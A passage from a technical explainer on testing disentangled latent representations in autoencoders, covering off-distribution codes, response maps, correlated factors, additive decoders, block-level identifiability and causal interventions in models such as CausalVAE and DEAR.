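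Reconstruction error averaged over all pixels can hide the loss of a small feature. A spot of 3 by 3 pixels covers about 0.2 per cent of a 64 by 64 image, so a model that omits it may have almost the same error as one that draws it. A more informative check measures each factor in the original images and again in the reconstructions decoded from their unchanged codes. If the spot is already missing from an image's reconstruction, changing that image's code can't show what happens when the spot grows.

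## What happens when the changed code is unlike any seen in training?

During training, the decoder receives only codes that come from the encoder. An experimenter who changes one number by hand can produce a code that the encoder would never output, even if the new number is ordinary on its own. Suppose two coordinates each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the dataset, and their correlation is 0.9. An image has the code (2, 2), and the experimenter changes the second number to −2. On each coordinate, about one image in 22 has a value at least 2 away from the mean, so neither 2 nor −2 is rare, and both are well inside the usual sweep from −3 to 3. But the coordinates are so strongly correlated that practically no image has 2 on one and −2 on the other.

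The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination is. It works like the squared distance from the average code, except that a step counts for more in directions where the codes vary little. For two coordinates with variance 1 and correlation ρ, it is

$$d^2=\frac{z_1^2-2\rho z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The point (2, 2) has a squared distance of (8 − 7.2)/0.19 = 4.2, while (2, −2) has a squared distance of (8 + 7.2)/0.19 = 80. If the codes follow a normal distribution, 12 per cent of them are further out than (2, 2), but only about four in a billion billion are further out than (2, −2), so (2, −2) is an off-distribution code.

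When the first coordinate is 2, the second has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so 95 per cent of its values fall between about 0.9 and 2.7. If we sweep the second coordinate through the whole numbers from −3 to 3, only 1 and 2 fall in that range. Copying the value from another image doesn't solve the problem. *Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that a code assembled from parts of two images may represent a combination of factors that never occurs in the data.

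A code with a small Mahalanobis distance can still be unlike any seen in training. For example, if two coordinates record hue as a position on a circle, the centre of the circle is the average code and has a distance of 0, but the encoder maps no image there.

### What the decoder draws there

Training doesn't determine what the decoder does with codes unlike any seen in training. The decoded image may be blurred, switch to another kind of image, or be exactly right.

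*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studied this without an encoder. The researchers gave a network the true horizontal and vertical positions of a blurry spot as separate inputs and trained it to draw the spot. They left out every training image with a spot centred in a square region in the middle of the picture. The remaining images covered every horizontal position and every vertical position, but not the combinations in that region. When given one of those combinations, the network drew several spots that lined up with the requested horizontal or vertical position, as if it had overlaid training images that matched on one of the two.

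The researchers set the inputs in this experiment to the true position, so we know what those inputs represented. A strange picture is therefore not evidence that a coordinate lacks the factor. *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* also reports only weak generalisation to combinations of factors missing from training, even when the decoder received perfectly separated factors.

A clean decoded image can also be wrong. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, trained models on dSprites without any squares in the right half of the image. When they gave the models a square on the right, the models typically drew an ellipse there. An ellipse on the right is a normal dSprites image, so someone who didn't know the target would see nothing wrong. On 3DShapes, a model given a pill shape in a colour that pills never had in training drew a sphere in that colour.

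Montero and colleagues found that the encoder also failed, mapping the unseen combinations to codes that overlapped with those of familiar images. Tests that re-encode the decoded picture can therefore give wrong results even when the decoder is right.

### Mapping the codes with a round trip

Leeb and colleagues nevertheless use re-encoding to find out where the data's codes lie. Their method relies on the tendency of the round trip h(z) to move an unusual code towards the codes of real images. The displacement is

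$$u(z)=h(z)-z$$

Leeb and colleagues use the term "response map" for a field of arrows showing the displacement at each point of a grid over two coordinates, with the others kept fixed.

Arrows can also be short where there is no data. Suppose a code has one coordinate, images are encoded at −1 and 1, and the displacement is (z − z³)/2. The displacement is zero at −1 and 1, but also at 0, halfway between them. Codes near 1 move towards 1, while codes near 0 move away from 0. The divergence measures how quickly arrows spread apart. With one coordinate, it is the slope of the displacement, which is −1 at both data points and 0.5 at 0. A region with positive divergence may be a hole, where few or no images are encoded and the encoder is poor at recovering codes from decoded images.

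Leeb and colleagues also compute the mean curvature,

$$H(z)=-\tfrac12\,\nabla\cdot\frac{u(z)}{|u(z)|}$$

This curvature is minus half the divergence of the arrows after scaling them all to the same length. It is highest where arrows from different sides meet, so lines of high curvature trace the data.

They first tried this on artificial data, 1,024 points from the two strands of a double helix. A VAE compressed each point's three coordinates into a code of two numbers. Nearly all the encoded points were in regions of positive curvature. When the researchers decoded points along a straight line between two codes, the decoded path jumped from one strand to the other twice. When they instead chose a path that stayed in regions of high curvature, the decoded points followed the helix much more closely.

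The same comparison was repeated on 3DShapes, using the β-VAE with 24 coordinates. In the plane of coordinates 13 and 14, the data lay along a strongly curved region. Halfway along the straight line between two codes, the decoder produced blurry, unrealistic shadows, which did not appear on the path through high curvature. A traversal is also a straight line, so it can cross a hole in the data too. The blur would then come from the path and need not mean that either coordinate matches its factor poorly.

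Codes far from the training data don't always decode to bad pictures, though. In a VAE that compressed handwritten digits to two coordinates, Leeb and colleagues decoded codes as far out as 4 on each coordinate and still got recognisable digits. Divergence was instead high at the boundaries between different digits or stroke widths. A decoder that treats a distant code like a familiar one produces a clean image, but the image may not show the full change the experimenter intended.

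A response map with 100 values per coordinate takes 10,000 round trips for two coordinates, but 10²⁰ for ten, so Leeb and colleagues use the latent response matrix to choose pairs of related coordinates. The maps also follow the coordinate axes, so they can miss structure that runs diagonally across several coordinates. Leeb and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't scale well to the large codes of high-quality image generators.

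Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, avoid the grid by starting from a single code and repeating the round trip until the code stops changing, at a point they call an attractor. They also prove that if the round trip always brings nearby codes closer together, the displacement is locally proportional to the gradient of the log-density of the codes, so each arrow points towards more common codes. This condition fails at a hole like the one in the example above, where the round trip pushes nearby codes apart.

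They tested this on a large vision model trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. They found the attractors of 2,000 training images, then scored each new image by the average distance between its path and those attractors. On four other image collections, this score separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score based on the nearest training codes had an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.89. However, the unfamiliar codes all came from real images, and a code changed by hand may be unusual in a different way.

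### When factors vary together in the training data

If two factors are correlated in the training images, a code that gives each factor its own coordinate will have correlated coordinates, as in the example with (2, −2). The usual VAE prior assumes independent coordinates, so training penalises this arrangement. The model can avoid the penalty by mixing the factors. With a correlation of 0.9, it could store

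$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{3.8}},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt{0.2}}$$

These have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, but changing either one alters both factors.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues prove a general version of this in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2021). If the prior treats the coordinates as independent but the true factors are dependent, a disentangled model can't reach the highest possible likelihood, but an entangled one can. This is a stronger obstacle than the impossibility theorem, which shows only that entangled models can do as well as disentangled ones.

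They then trained 4,260 models to test this in practice. In one set of experiments, they drew images from 3DShapes so that larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles, with the combinations scattered around a line. A smaller spread σ around that line, measured as a fraction of each factor's range, meant a stronger correlation. At σ = 0.2, the strongest correlation, traversals typically showed two coordinates that each changed both size and orientation. One moved along the line, making the object larger while turning the view. The other moved across the line, often covering only the narrow range of combinations in the training images. These traversals can look clean because they stay near the data, even though neither coordinate changes size without also changing orientation.

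Common disentanglement scores, including DCI and MIG, showed no clear trend as the correlation grew stronger. Of 180 models trained on the same data, even the one with the highest DCI score mixed size and orientation in its traversals. Träuble and colleagues say the scores didn't reflect this mixing partly because they average over all the factors, most of which the models still separated. But when they computed the scores for just the two correlated factors, only DCI clearly showed that the models mixed them.

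They therefore used a score for each pair of factors. As in DCI, they measured how important each coordinate is for predicting each factor, but kept only the links above a threshold. The pair's score is the highest threshold at which shared coordinates still connect the two factors, so a higher score means more mixing. The table gives averages over 180 models for each strength of correlation.

| Spread around the line (σ) | Size and orientation | Median of other pairs | Size and orientation, after repair with 100 labels |
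|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.09 | not reported |
| No correlation | 0.08 | 0.08 | not reported |

The effect was smaller on the other datasets. On dSprites, the score for a correlated pair rose from 0.11 without correlation to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and on MPI3D it rose from 0.16 to 0.20.

The repair in the last column needs the true size and orientation of 100 images. It has three steps:

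1. Find the two coordinates that best predict these factors.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the factors from those coordinates.
3. Replace the two coordinates with the predictions.

The lower scores show that the repaired code separates the factors better when they are read from it. Editing an image would also require running the regression backwards to find a change to the original coordinates that alters size but not orientation. Even then, the decoder may not have been trained on codes like the resulting one.

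Träuble and colleagues also trained models on pairs of images that differed in only one factor. The pairs still followed the correlation, so two images that differed in size usually differed only slightly. Even so, many of these models reached a perfect DCI score, and in the best one at σ = 0.2, the traversals changed size and orientation separately.

Some of the entangled models also handled unseen combinations well. The researchers gave the model with the highest DCI score images of combinations that had almost no chance of appearing in training, such as a large object at a small viewing angle. It reconstructed them, and traversals from their codes still changed the other factors as expected. The encoder had placed the new codes about where they would fall if the pattern of the training codes were extended.

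This result is more encouraging than those of Montero and colleagues, but it comes from inspecting a few models, and the two studies left out different things. Size and viewing angle can be extended along a scale, but no such scale connects a square to an ellipse. This difference can't fully explain the results, because the spot in the experiment by Liang and colleagues also varied along smooth scales. Success with one pair of factors is therefore weak evidence of success with another.

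### Moving along a direction estimated from data

One response is to change several coordinates together so that the code stays near the data. *FlexCausal* assigns each labelled factor a block, a group of coordinates that together represent it. The paper argues that setting a block to a constant often produces a code far from any in the data, because the codes fill the space so sparsely. It therefore estimates a direction during training. In each batch, it averages the block's values over the images with the highest labels for the factor and over those with the lowest, and keeps a running average of both. If these averages are μ⁺ and μ⁻, the intervention is

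$$z'=z+\tau\,(\mu^+-\mu^-)$$

where τ sets the size of the change.

Suppose the two correlated coordinates from the first example form a block, and the label depends on the first. Images with high and low labels then differ 0.9 times as much on the second coordinate as on the first. Moving from (0, 0) in the direction of this difference until the first coordinate reaches 2 gives (2, 1.8), which has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4. Changing only the first coordinate gives (2, 0), which has a squared distance of 21.

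But the move to (2, 1.8) changes both coordinates, so if the object grows, we can't tell which one was responsible. That doesn't matter for editing pictures, but someone who claims that the first coordinate represents size has to change it alone. They can limit the distance by using only values that occur together with the rest of the code.

Moving a code along a direction can also produce a code unlike any seen in training. *FlexCausal* introduces a dataset of rendered images in which light passes through a coloured filter, and the filter's height clusters around two values, 1.1 and 1.8. The straight line between the average codes of low and high filters may cross the gap between these clusters. Even if it doesn't, a large enough τ will take the code beyond the training data.

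The paper compares its model with CausalVAE, an earlier model that also represents causal links between factors. The results below use MIC and TIC, which measure how strongly the latent variables are associated with the labels and each have a maximum of 100.

| Dataset | MIC, CausalVAE | MIC, *FlexCausal* | TIC, CausalVAE | TIC, *FlexCausal* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 95.6 | 98.9 | 76.9 | 89.5 |
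| Pendulum | 91.1 | 98.9 | 82.1 | 90.1 |
| CelebA, smiling | 57.7 | 60.3 | 48.5 | 54.9 |
| CelebA, age | 41.8 | 41.6 | 33.0 | 37.2 |

*FlexCausal* scores higher in every comparison except MIC for age, although the paper describes it as best throughout. But these scores measure only how well the code matches the labels, so they would be the same whatever intervention rule the experimenter used. The paper removes parts of the model one at a time to measure their contribution, but doesn't compare using the estimated direction with setting a constant. The only support for using the direction is therefore the argument and the example pictures.

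### Decoders built for new combinations

The other response is to restrict the decoder so that its behaviour on familiar codes determines what it does with unfamiliar ones. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study decoders that draw a separate picture for each block of coordinates and add the pictures together. With two blocks,

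$$g(z_A,z_B)=g_A(z_A)+g_B(z_B)$$

Suppose the blocks represent two balls, and the training images never show both balls high up. For any additive decoder,

$$g(\text{high},\text{high})=g(\text{high},\text{low})+g(\text{low},\text{high})-g(\text{low},\text{low})$$

All three pictures on the right occur in training. If the decoder draws them correctly, and the real images are additive too, the unseen picture must also be correct.

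This equation assumes that each block already corresponds to one ball. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that training on reconstruction alone will ensure this, under these conditions:

- The real images are additive in the same blocks, and different factor values always give different images.
- The learned decoder is additive, smooth and invertible, the encoder is continuous, and the code has as many coordinates as there are factors.
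- The model reconstructs the training images perfectly.
- The real image process is sufficiently non-linear, which rules out the mixing that a linear process would allow.
- The factors vary continuously, and it is possible to get from any training combination to any other by gradual changes without leaving the training set.
- Each block's own picture is different for every value of that block.

Each learned block then matches one true block, although the coordinates inside a block may still be mixed. The decoder is also correct for every combination of block values, provided that each value occurs somewhere in training. This holds even if the factors are correlated in training and some combinations never appear. Lachapelle and colleagues call this Cartesian-product extrapolation. The result guarantees a realistic image only if the new combination is possible.

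An experiment tested the theory on images of two coloured balls, comparing an additive decoder with an ordinary one over ten random starts. The score, out of 100, measures how well each ball's position can be predicted from its matching part of the code.

| Images | Ordinary decoder | Additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Balls move vertically, never both high in training | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| The same models, tested on images with both balls high | 73.7 | 89.5 |
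| Balls move in two directions, independent positions | 53.9 | 92.2 |
| Balls move in two directions, dependent positions | 78.1 | 99.9 |

Both decoders reconstructed the training images with very small errors. Given codes for two high balls, the additive decoder drew them, but the ordinary decoder did not. This supports the paper's argument that disentanglement is not enough for extrapolation, because two decoders can produce the same images from all the training codes and still produce different images from other codes.

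The theorem's conditions exclude many ordinary scenes. If one ball hides part of another, the image is not the sum of a picture of each ball, so Lachapelle and colleagues removed such images from the tests with movement in two directions. The horizontal and vertical positions of one ball also have to share a block, because a spot isn't the sum of a picture for its column and one for its row. The theorem therefore doesn't help with the missing positions in the experiment by Liang and colleagues. It also doesn't cover *FlexCausal*, whose decoder adds up features from its blocks but then passes the sum through further learned layers.

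*Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026) proposes a different decoder design and tests it on a similar task, with a square region of positions missing from training. Standard convolutional and VAE decoders made large errors in that region, while the new decoder remained accurate. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) also reports significant gains from fixing the decoder's form, but warns that the assumptions behind such designs may not hold for real-world data. Its experiments don't include real photographs, because a rigorous test requires knowing all the factors in each image.

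## Should one coordinate be changed, or a group?

Most of the tests described so far change one coordinate at a time, and a good representation can fail such a test. For example, a model might record an object's angle θ as two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, point out that this pair keeps similar orientations close together, whereas a single number would put 1° and 359° at opposite ends of its range.

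Every angle gives a code on a circle of radius 1. An object at 30° has the code (0.87, 0.50). The table shows what happens when an experimenter sweeps the first coordinate and leaves the second at 0.50.

| First coordinate | Distance from the centre | Direction of the code |
|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 1.12 | 153° |
| −0.87 | 1.00 | 150° |
| 0.00 | 0.50 | 90° |
| 0.87 | 1.00 | 30° |
| 1.00 | 1.12 | 27° |

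Only two of these codes are on the circle, so the decoder has never seen the others. Even if it ignores the distance and uses only the direction, the object turns from 153° to 27° and never points downwards. If the object starts at 210°, the same sweep covers 207° to 333° instead. The coordinate seems to control part of the orientation, and a different part for each image. To turn the object by an angle δ, the experimenter has to change both numbers:

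$$z_1'=z_1\cos\delta-z_2\sin\delta,\qquad z_2'=z_1\sin\delta+z_2\cos\delta$$

For δ = 90°, the code becomes (−0.50, 0.87), which is an angle of 120°.

Scores designed for one coordinate per factor have the same problem. If all orientations are equally common, the sine and the cosine carry the same amount of information about orientation, so its mutual information gap is zero. Ridgeway and Mozer therefore require each coordinate to carry at most one factor, but they allow a factor to use many coordinates. They add that requiring a compact code may make training harder.

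Trained models spread a circular factor such as hue over two coordinates. Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, trained a β-VAE on 100,000 images of an object that varied only in hue and size. Knowing one coordinate removed 67 per cent of the uncertainty about hue, and knowing another removed 58 per cent. When they swept the first coordinate, the colour always went from green or cyan at one end to red or magenta at the other. The starting image determined whether it passed through yellow and orange or through blue and purple.

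Gupta and colleagues count this as a failure to represent the colour circle, and it is one for anyone who wants a single hue control. But a linear classifier scored 0.95 out of 1 at predicting the factors from the whole code, so the two coordinates may work as a pair. The traversals change one coordinate at a time, so they can't test this. Gupta and colleagues' own method gives hue a single axis that closes into a loop, but the designer has to specify in advance that a factor is circular.

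### What the guarantees leave open

Many proofs that a model must recover the true factors apply only to whole blocks of coordinates, including those for the additive decoders of Lachapelle and colleagues. If each block represents a ball, one model may store the ball's horizontal and vertical positions, while another stores its positions along two diagonals. Changing one coordinate in the second model moves the ball diagonally. Such mixing makes single coordinates unreliable, but here it stays within one ball's block, so the other ball doesn't move. In a test of the encoder, moving one ball along one axis changed at most two coordinates of the additive model's code, but more than two of the ordinary model's.

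Asking for smaller blocks would give a stronger guarantee, but Lachapelle and colleagues note that it also restricts what the decoder can draw.

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) prove the same kind of result from different assumptions in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They study models trained on pairs of altered copies of an image, such as two crops with different colours. They call the factors that the copies share "content" and those that may differ "style". Under their conditions, the model recovers the content as a block, up to an invertible function. The factors inside the block can depend on one another, and the proof doesn't separate them.

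*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) instead makes assumptions about how factors affect pixels. In the simplest case, each factor controls its own set of pixels. A weaker condition lets the sets overlap as long as neither contains the other, which allows for shadows and partly hidden objects. The proofs also require that no block splits into smaller parts that are independent in the same sense, because a model could otherwise recombine those parts. Under these conditions, the blocks can again be recovered up to their order and an invertible change inside each one.

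### When does a block keep its meaning?

When two models store the same block in different coordinates, setting the block may not mean the same thing in both. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) works out which differences between models are harmless.

Two causal models can describe the code. The variables of the low-level model are the coordinates, and the variables of the high-level model are concepts a person would use, such as the angle of an object. Each concept has its own block of coordinates, and a fixed rule computes the concept's value from that block alone. For the angle, the rule gives the direction of the point (z₁, z₂). Setting a whole block by hand and then applying the rules must also give the same result as setting the concept directly in the high-level model. This relation between the models is called a constructive causal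 abstraction.

Now let T be any invertible function that turns the codes of one model into those of another. Zaghw and colleagues prove that T preserves every such block-to-concept reading exactly when it has the form

$$T=\sigma\circ D,\qquad D=(D_1,\dots,D_B)$$

Each Dᵦ is an invertible function that acts only inside block b, and σ then reorders the coordinates. The reordering must be compatible, meaning that one coordinate can replace another only if both have the same possible values. No larger class of changes has this property.

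The guarantee holds only if the experimenter updates the reading along with the code. If πᵦ is the old rule for computing concept b, the new rule first undoes the reordering and then the change inside the block:

$$\pi_b^{\text{new}}=\pi_b\circ D_b^{-1}\circ\sigma_b^{-1}$$

Each step uses only the coordinates that now belong to block b, which proves one direction of the theorem. The proof of the other direction uses a reading that keeps the complete value of every block. If T preserves that reading, each old block must be computable from its own group of new coordinates, so T must have the stated form.

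A small example shows how mixing two blocks breaks an intervention. Let x₁ be 1 if an object is large and 0 if it is small, and let x₂ be 1 if it is red and 0 if it is not. Each is a block of its own. A second model stores

$$y_1=x_1\oplus x_2,\qquad y_2=x_2$$

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when the two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. The change is invertible because x₁ = y₁ ⊕ y₂, so the second model loses no information. The last column of the table shows the code that makes the object small in the second model.

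| Original code (x₁, x₂) | Second model's code (y₁, y₂) | Second model's code after setting x₁ to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

To make the object small, the experimenter has to copy the current value of y₂ into y₁, because no constant works for every object. For example, setting y₁ to 0 makes red objects large and all others small. Size now depends on both coordinates and colour also depends on y₂, so the two concepts can't have separate blocks. If size and colour had formed a single block, the same change would have been harmless.

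However, some concepts can still be read correctly when blocks are mixed. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with four binary variables in two blocks, where the concepts are x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₃ ⊕ x₄. If a second model adds x₃ to both x₁ and x₂ by XOR, the blocks are mixed, but x₃ cancels out of the first concept. A successful intervention on one concept therefore doesn't prove that a model has kept its blocks separate.

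### Transferring an edit between models

Zaghw and colleagues also tested this on artificial data. Each observation was a list of ten numbers, the sum of one contribution from the factors s₁ and u₁ and another from s₂ and u₂. Each autoencoder had a code of four numbers, split into two blocks of two, and an additive decoder with one branch for each block. The concepts were s₁ and s₂, while u₁ and u₂ were details that an edit should leave unchanged.

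They trained one reference model and ten others, and kept only those with a reconstruction error of at most 0.01, measured as a share of the variance in the data. Four of the ten passed. They then made edits in these steps:

1. Using examples with known values of s₁ and s₂, find out which reference block carries which concept, and fit a linear rule that reads the concept from the block.
2. Encode an observation with the reference model, and change one block so that its concept has a new value.
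3. Translate the new block into another model's coordinates, with a linear function fitted to both models' codes for the same observations.
4. Put the translated block into the other model's code for the observation, and decode.
5. Compare the result with the observation that the true process produces when only that concept changes.

| Model | Reconstruction error | Error after changing s₁ | Error after changing s₂ |
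|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.0073 | 0.0074 | 0.0074 |
| Recipient 1 | 0.0079 | 0.0119 | 0.0105 |
| Recipient 2 | 0.0078 | 0.0093 | 0.0103 |
| Recipient 3 | 0.0078 | 0.0106 | 0.0110 |
| Recipient 4 | 0.0078 | 0.0095 | 0.0109 |

In the reference model, an edited observation was almost as accurate as an ordinary reconstruction. Transferring the edit added between 0.0016 and 0.0040 to each recipient's reconstruction error, which is less than half a per cent of the variance.

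The result applies only to models that reconstruct well. The six excluded models had errors of about 0.10, and nobody tested edits on them. Zaghw and colleagues set the threshold in advance and applied it before making any edits, so they didn't select models by whether their edits worked. But the filter is especially useful here because a theorem links accurate reconstruction to recovering the blocks in additive decoders. It would be much less informative for an ordinary autoencoder.

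The method needed labelled examples only to establish what the reference model's blocks meant. Training the autoencoders and the functions that translate between models required no labels. Without labels, an experimenter could still have matched the blocks of different models, but wouldn't have known which block to change for s₁.

The experiment's most favorable assumption is that the decoder's architecture matches the structure of the data. The decoder had two branches of two coordinates each because the data came from two pairs of factors. With photographs, nobody knows the right number of blocks or their sizes. The experiment illustrates the theorem's guarantee that edits transfer when blocks are separate, but it does not test the harm from mixing blocks because it included no model with mixed blocks.

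### Many block values for one concept value

To set s₁ to 0.5, the experimenter needs a rule for choosing among the block values that produce this value. Each block has two coordinates and s₁ is one number, so a line of block values gives s₁ = 0.5, and u₁ varies along that line.

Zaghw and colleagues take the point on the line nearest to the block's current value. If the linear reading is π(z) = w·z + c and the requested value is s*, that point is

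$$z^*=z+\frac{s^*-\pi(z)}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

For example, let w = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 0. A block at (1, 0) has a concept value of 0.6. To raise it to 1.1, the rule moves the block to (1.3, 0.4). Suppose another model stores the same block but multiplies the second coordinate by ten. In that model, the nearest point with a concept value of 1.1 is about (1.82, 0.01) when converted back to the first model's units. The two edits produce the same concept value but may change the rest of the picture differently.

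The nearest-point rule depends on the coordinates inside a block, even though the theorem makes them irrelevant to the block's meaning. In the experiment, the point was chosen once, in the reference model, and then translated, which avoided this problem. The choice evidently left u₁ and u₂ almost unchanged, since the reference model's error barely rose, but the rule does not guarantee this.

The nearest point can also be far from the data. In the angle example, a code's angle depends only on its direction from the centre, not its distance. From 30° on the circle, the nearest code at 100° is only 0.34 from the centre, where the encoder places no images. Copying the whole block from another image with the requested angle avoids this, but also copies anything else the block records.

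### How large is a block?

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many dimensions a visual concept needs. They adapted the sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild a network's internal activations instead of images, using only a few of its many coordinates at once. Their version switches whole blocks of coordinates on and off. On artificial data with known blocks, it recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance in each factor's contribution, compared with 53 per cent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

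They then applied it to DINOv3, a large vision network. Even when they allowed each block 16 dimensions, the average block used about three, and the most compact description of the activations had blocks of two to four dimensions. One block covered a range of appearances from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets. In such a block, the length of the coordinate vector indicates how strongly the concept is present, and its direction indicates which version of it is present. The individual coordinates have no fixed meaning, because rotating them inside the block changes neither the reconstruction nor the training penalty.

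A block with three dimensions may represent fewer than three factors, since an angle alone takes up two. Fel and colleagues found a more extreme case in InceptionV1, an older image classifier with neurons that detect curves. Each of these neurons responds to a narrow range of orientations, as does each coordinate of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but a single block covers the full circle. As a curve makes one full turn, the block's values go round once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. These three planes account for 89 per cent of the block's variance, so one factor occupies about six dimensions. Changing one coordinate at a time would have revealed many separate controls, each for a narrow range of orientations.

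Fel and colleagues also changed blocks inside an image generator, moving along the curved set of values that real activations take rather than in a straight line.

A group can also be too large. The whole code controls every factor the model can draw, but changing all of it at once doesn't show where the model stores size or colour. A claim about a group therefore needs the same check as a claim about one coordinate, which is whether changing it leaves the other factors unchanged. The off-diagonal entries of the latent response matrix can suggest which coordinates belong together.

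For some factors, changing a small block of coordinates is not enough. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, prove that no continuous encoder can confine rotation to its own block for every possible image. For example, an equilateral triangle with a tiny mark on one corner looks almost the same after a 120° turn, but the rotation block has to represent two quite different angles. The encoder's output must therefore jump between nearly identical images.

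Bouchacourt and colleagues also ran into this problem in practice, though a dataset without symmetrical shapes might escape it. They trained an autoencoder on pairs of images with a known rotation between them, and required it to produce the second image by rotating just two coordinates of the first image's code, as in the formula for the angle. This worked for many handwritten digits, but with 2,000 simple shapes in all orientations, the model often drew a different, stereotyped shape instead of the one it was given. They instead let rotation act on the entire code through a fixed operation, so an experimenter testing such a model has to apply that operation to all the coordinates at once.

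## What should happen when one factor causes another?

When one factor causes another, an intervention on the cause should also change the effect. The rule we have used so far, that a successful intervention changes the intended factor and leaves the others alone, therefore fails. To study such a case, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CausalVAE*, generated about 7,000 images of a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow. The angles of the light and the pendulum vary independently, between about −45° and 45°, and together they determine the shadow's position and length. Moving the light should therefore move the shadow, but moving the shadow should leave the light where it is.

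A structural causal model (SCM) makes these expectations precise. Each factor has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything else that affects it. Arrows from causes to effects form a graph without loops. For a simple example, take only the sideways positions of the light (l), the pendulum's weight (b) and the weight's shadow (p). If the light is three times as high above the ground as the weight, then

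$$p=1.5\,b-0.5\,l+\varepsilon_p$$

where ε_p covers small disturbances such as uneven ground. Nothing in the scene causes the positions of the light and the weight, so their equations contain only noise.

Intervening on a factor replaces its equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Suppose the light is at 2, the weight at 1 and the shadow at 0.6.

| Intervention | Light | Weight | Shadow | Possible scene? |
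|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Set the light to −2 and recompute the shadow | −2 | 1 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Set the light to −2 and keep the other coordinates (plain traversal) | −2 | 1 | 0.6 | No |
| Set the shadow to 2.6 | 2 | 1 | 2.6 | No |

### When an impossible scene is the right answer

A plain traversal changes one coordinate without updating the factors that depend on it. If it moves the light, the shadow stays where the light could not have cast it. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* that such a traversal intervenes on every variable, because it holds all the others constant. The impossible picture correctly shows what we would see if the light moved but the shadow were painted on the ground.

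Moving the light while keeping the shadow's coordinate fixed produces a picture that is useful for testing what the light's coordinate represents. If we had changed the shadow's coordinate too, we couldn't tell whether the light's coordinate also contained the shadow's position. But the picture is wrong as a prediction of what happens when the light moves. The error comes from the choice of intervention, since the decoder received the old shadow position and drew it.

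Other errors do come from the model, such as the pendulum swinging when only the light's coordinate changes, or the light moving when an experimenter sets the shadow. Both are wrong whether or not the experimenter recomputes the effects.

The 2022 paper *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* shows both kinds of intervention on one coordinate, using images of a robot arm and several touch-sensitive lights. When the researchers varied the arm's coordinate alone, only the arm moved. When they also computed the effects of the intervention, the arm could switch on lights, which in turn affected other lights.

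### Two standards of success

Suter and colleagues avoid the problem by defining factors so that none can affect another. By this standard the shadow is not a factor, because moving the light changes it. An ideal code has one coordinate for the light and one for the pendulum, and the decoder computes the shadow from them. A plain traversal of the light's coordinate should therefore move the shadow.

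In a structural causal model (SCM), the shadow's position and length are factors with their own coordinates. A traversal that changes only the light's coordinates should leave the shadow unchanged until the experimenter recomputes it. The same traversal can therefore succeed by one standard and fail by the other, so researchers need to state which factors should have their own coordinates.

### How CausalVAE and DEAR pass a change on

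Both CausalVAE, which served as the baseline for *FlexCausal*, and DEAR, the model that Shen and colleagues propose, follow a procedure that Pearl set out for causal models in general. In the small example, it has four steps:

1. **Infer the noise terms.** The equation predicts a shadow at 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, but the shadow is at 0.6, so ε_p = 0.1.
2. **Replace one equation.** Set l = −2.
3. **Recompute the downstream factors.** The new shadow position is 1.5 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.6.
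4. **Decode** the new code, (−2, 1, 2.6).

Keeping the noise term at 0.1 preserves what was specific to this image. DEAR can also sample new noise, which gives a range of images that the intervention could produce.

The two models carry out these steps differently, but each learns a matrix A, whose entry A_ij is the strength of the arrow from factor i to factor j.

| Step | CausalVAE | DEAR |
|---|---|---|
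| Infer the noise | The encoder outputs the noise ε, and a linear layer turns it into the factors, z = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ε | The encoder outputs the factors z, and the noise is f⁻¹(z) − Aᵀf⁻¹(z), where f is an invertible function applied to each coordinate |
| Replace an equation | Fix the chosen factor at both the input and the output of a second layer | Replace that factor's equation with a constant |
| Recompute | The second layer computes every other factor from its direct causes and its noise | Apply the equations one by one, causes before effects |
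| Decode | Pass the new factors to the decoder | Pass the new factors to the generator |

According to Yang and colleagues, one pass through CausalVAE's second layer updates only the direct effects of the chosen factor. That is enough for the pendulum, where every effect is direct. In practice, CausalVAE gives each factor a block of 4 coordinates for the pendulum images and 32 for faces.

### The evidence from pictures

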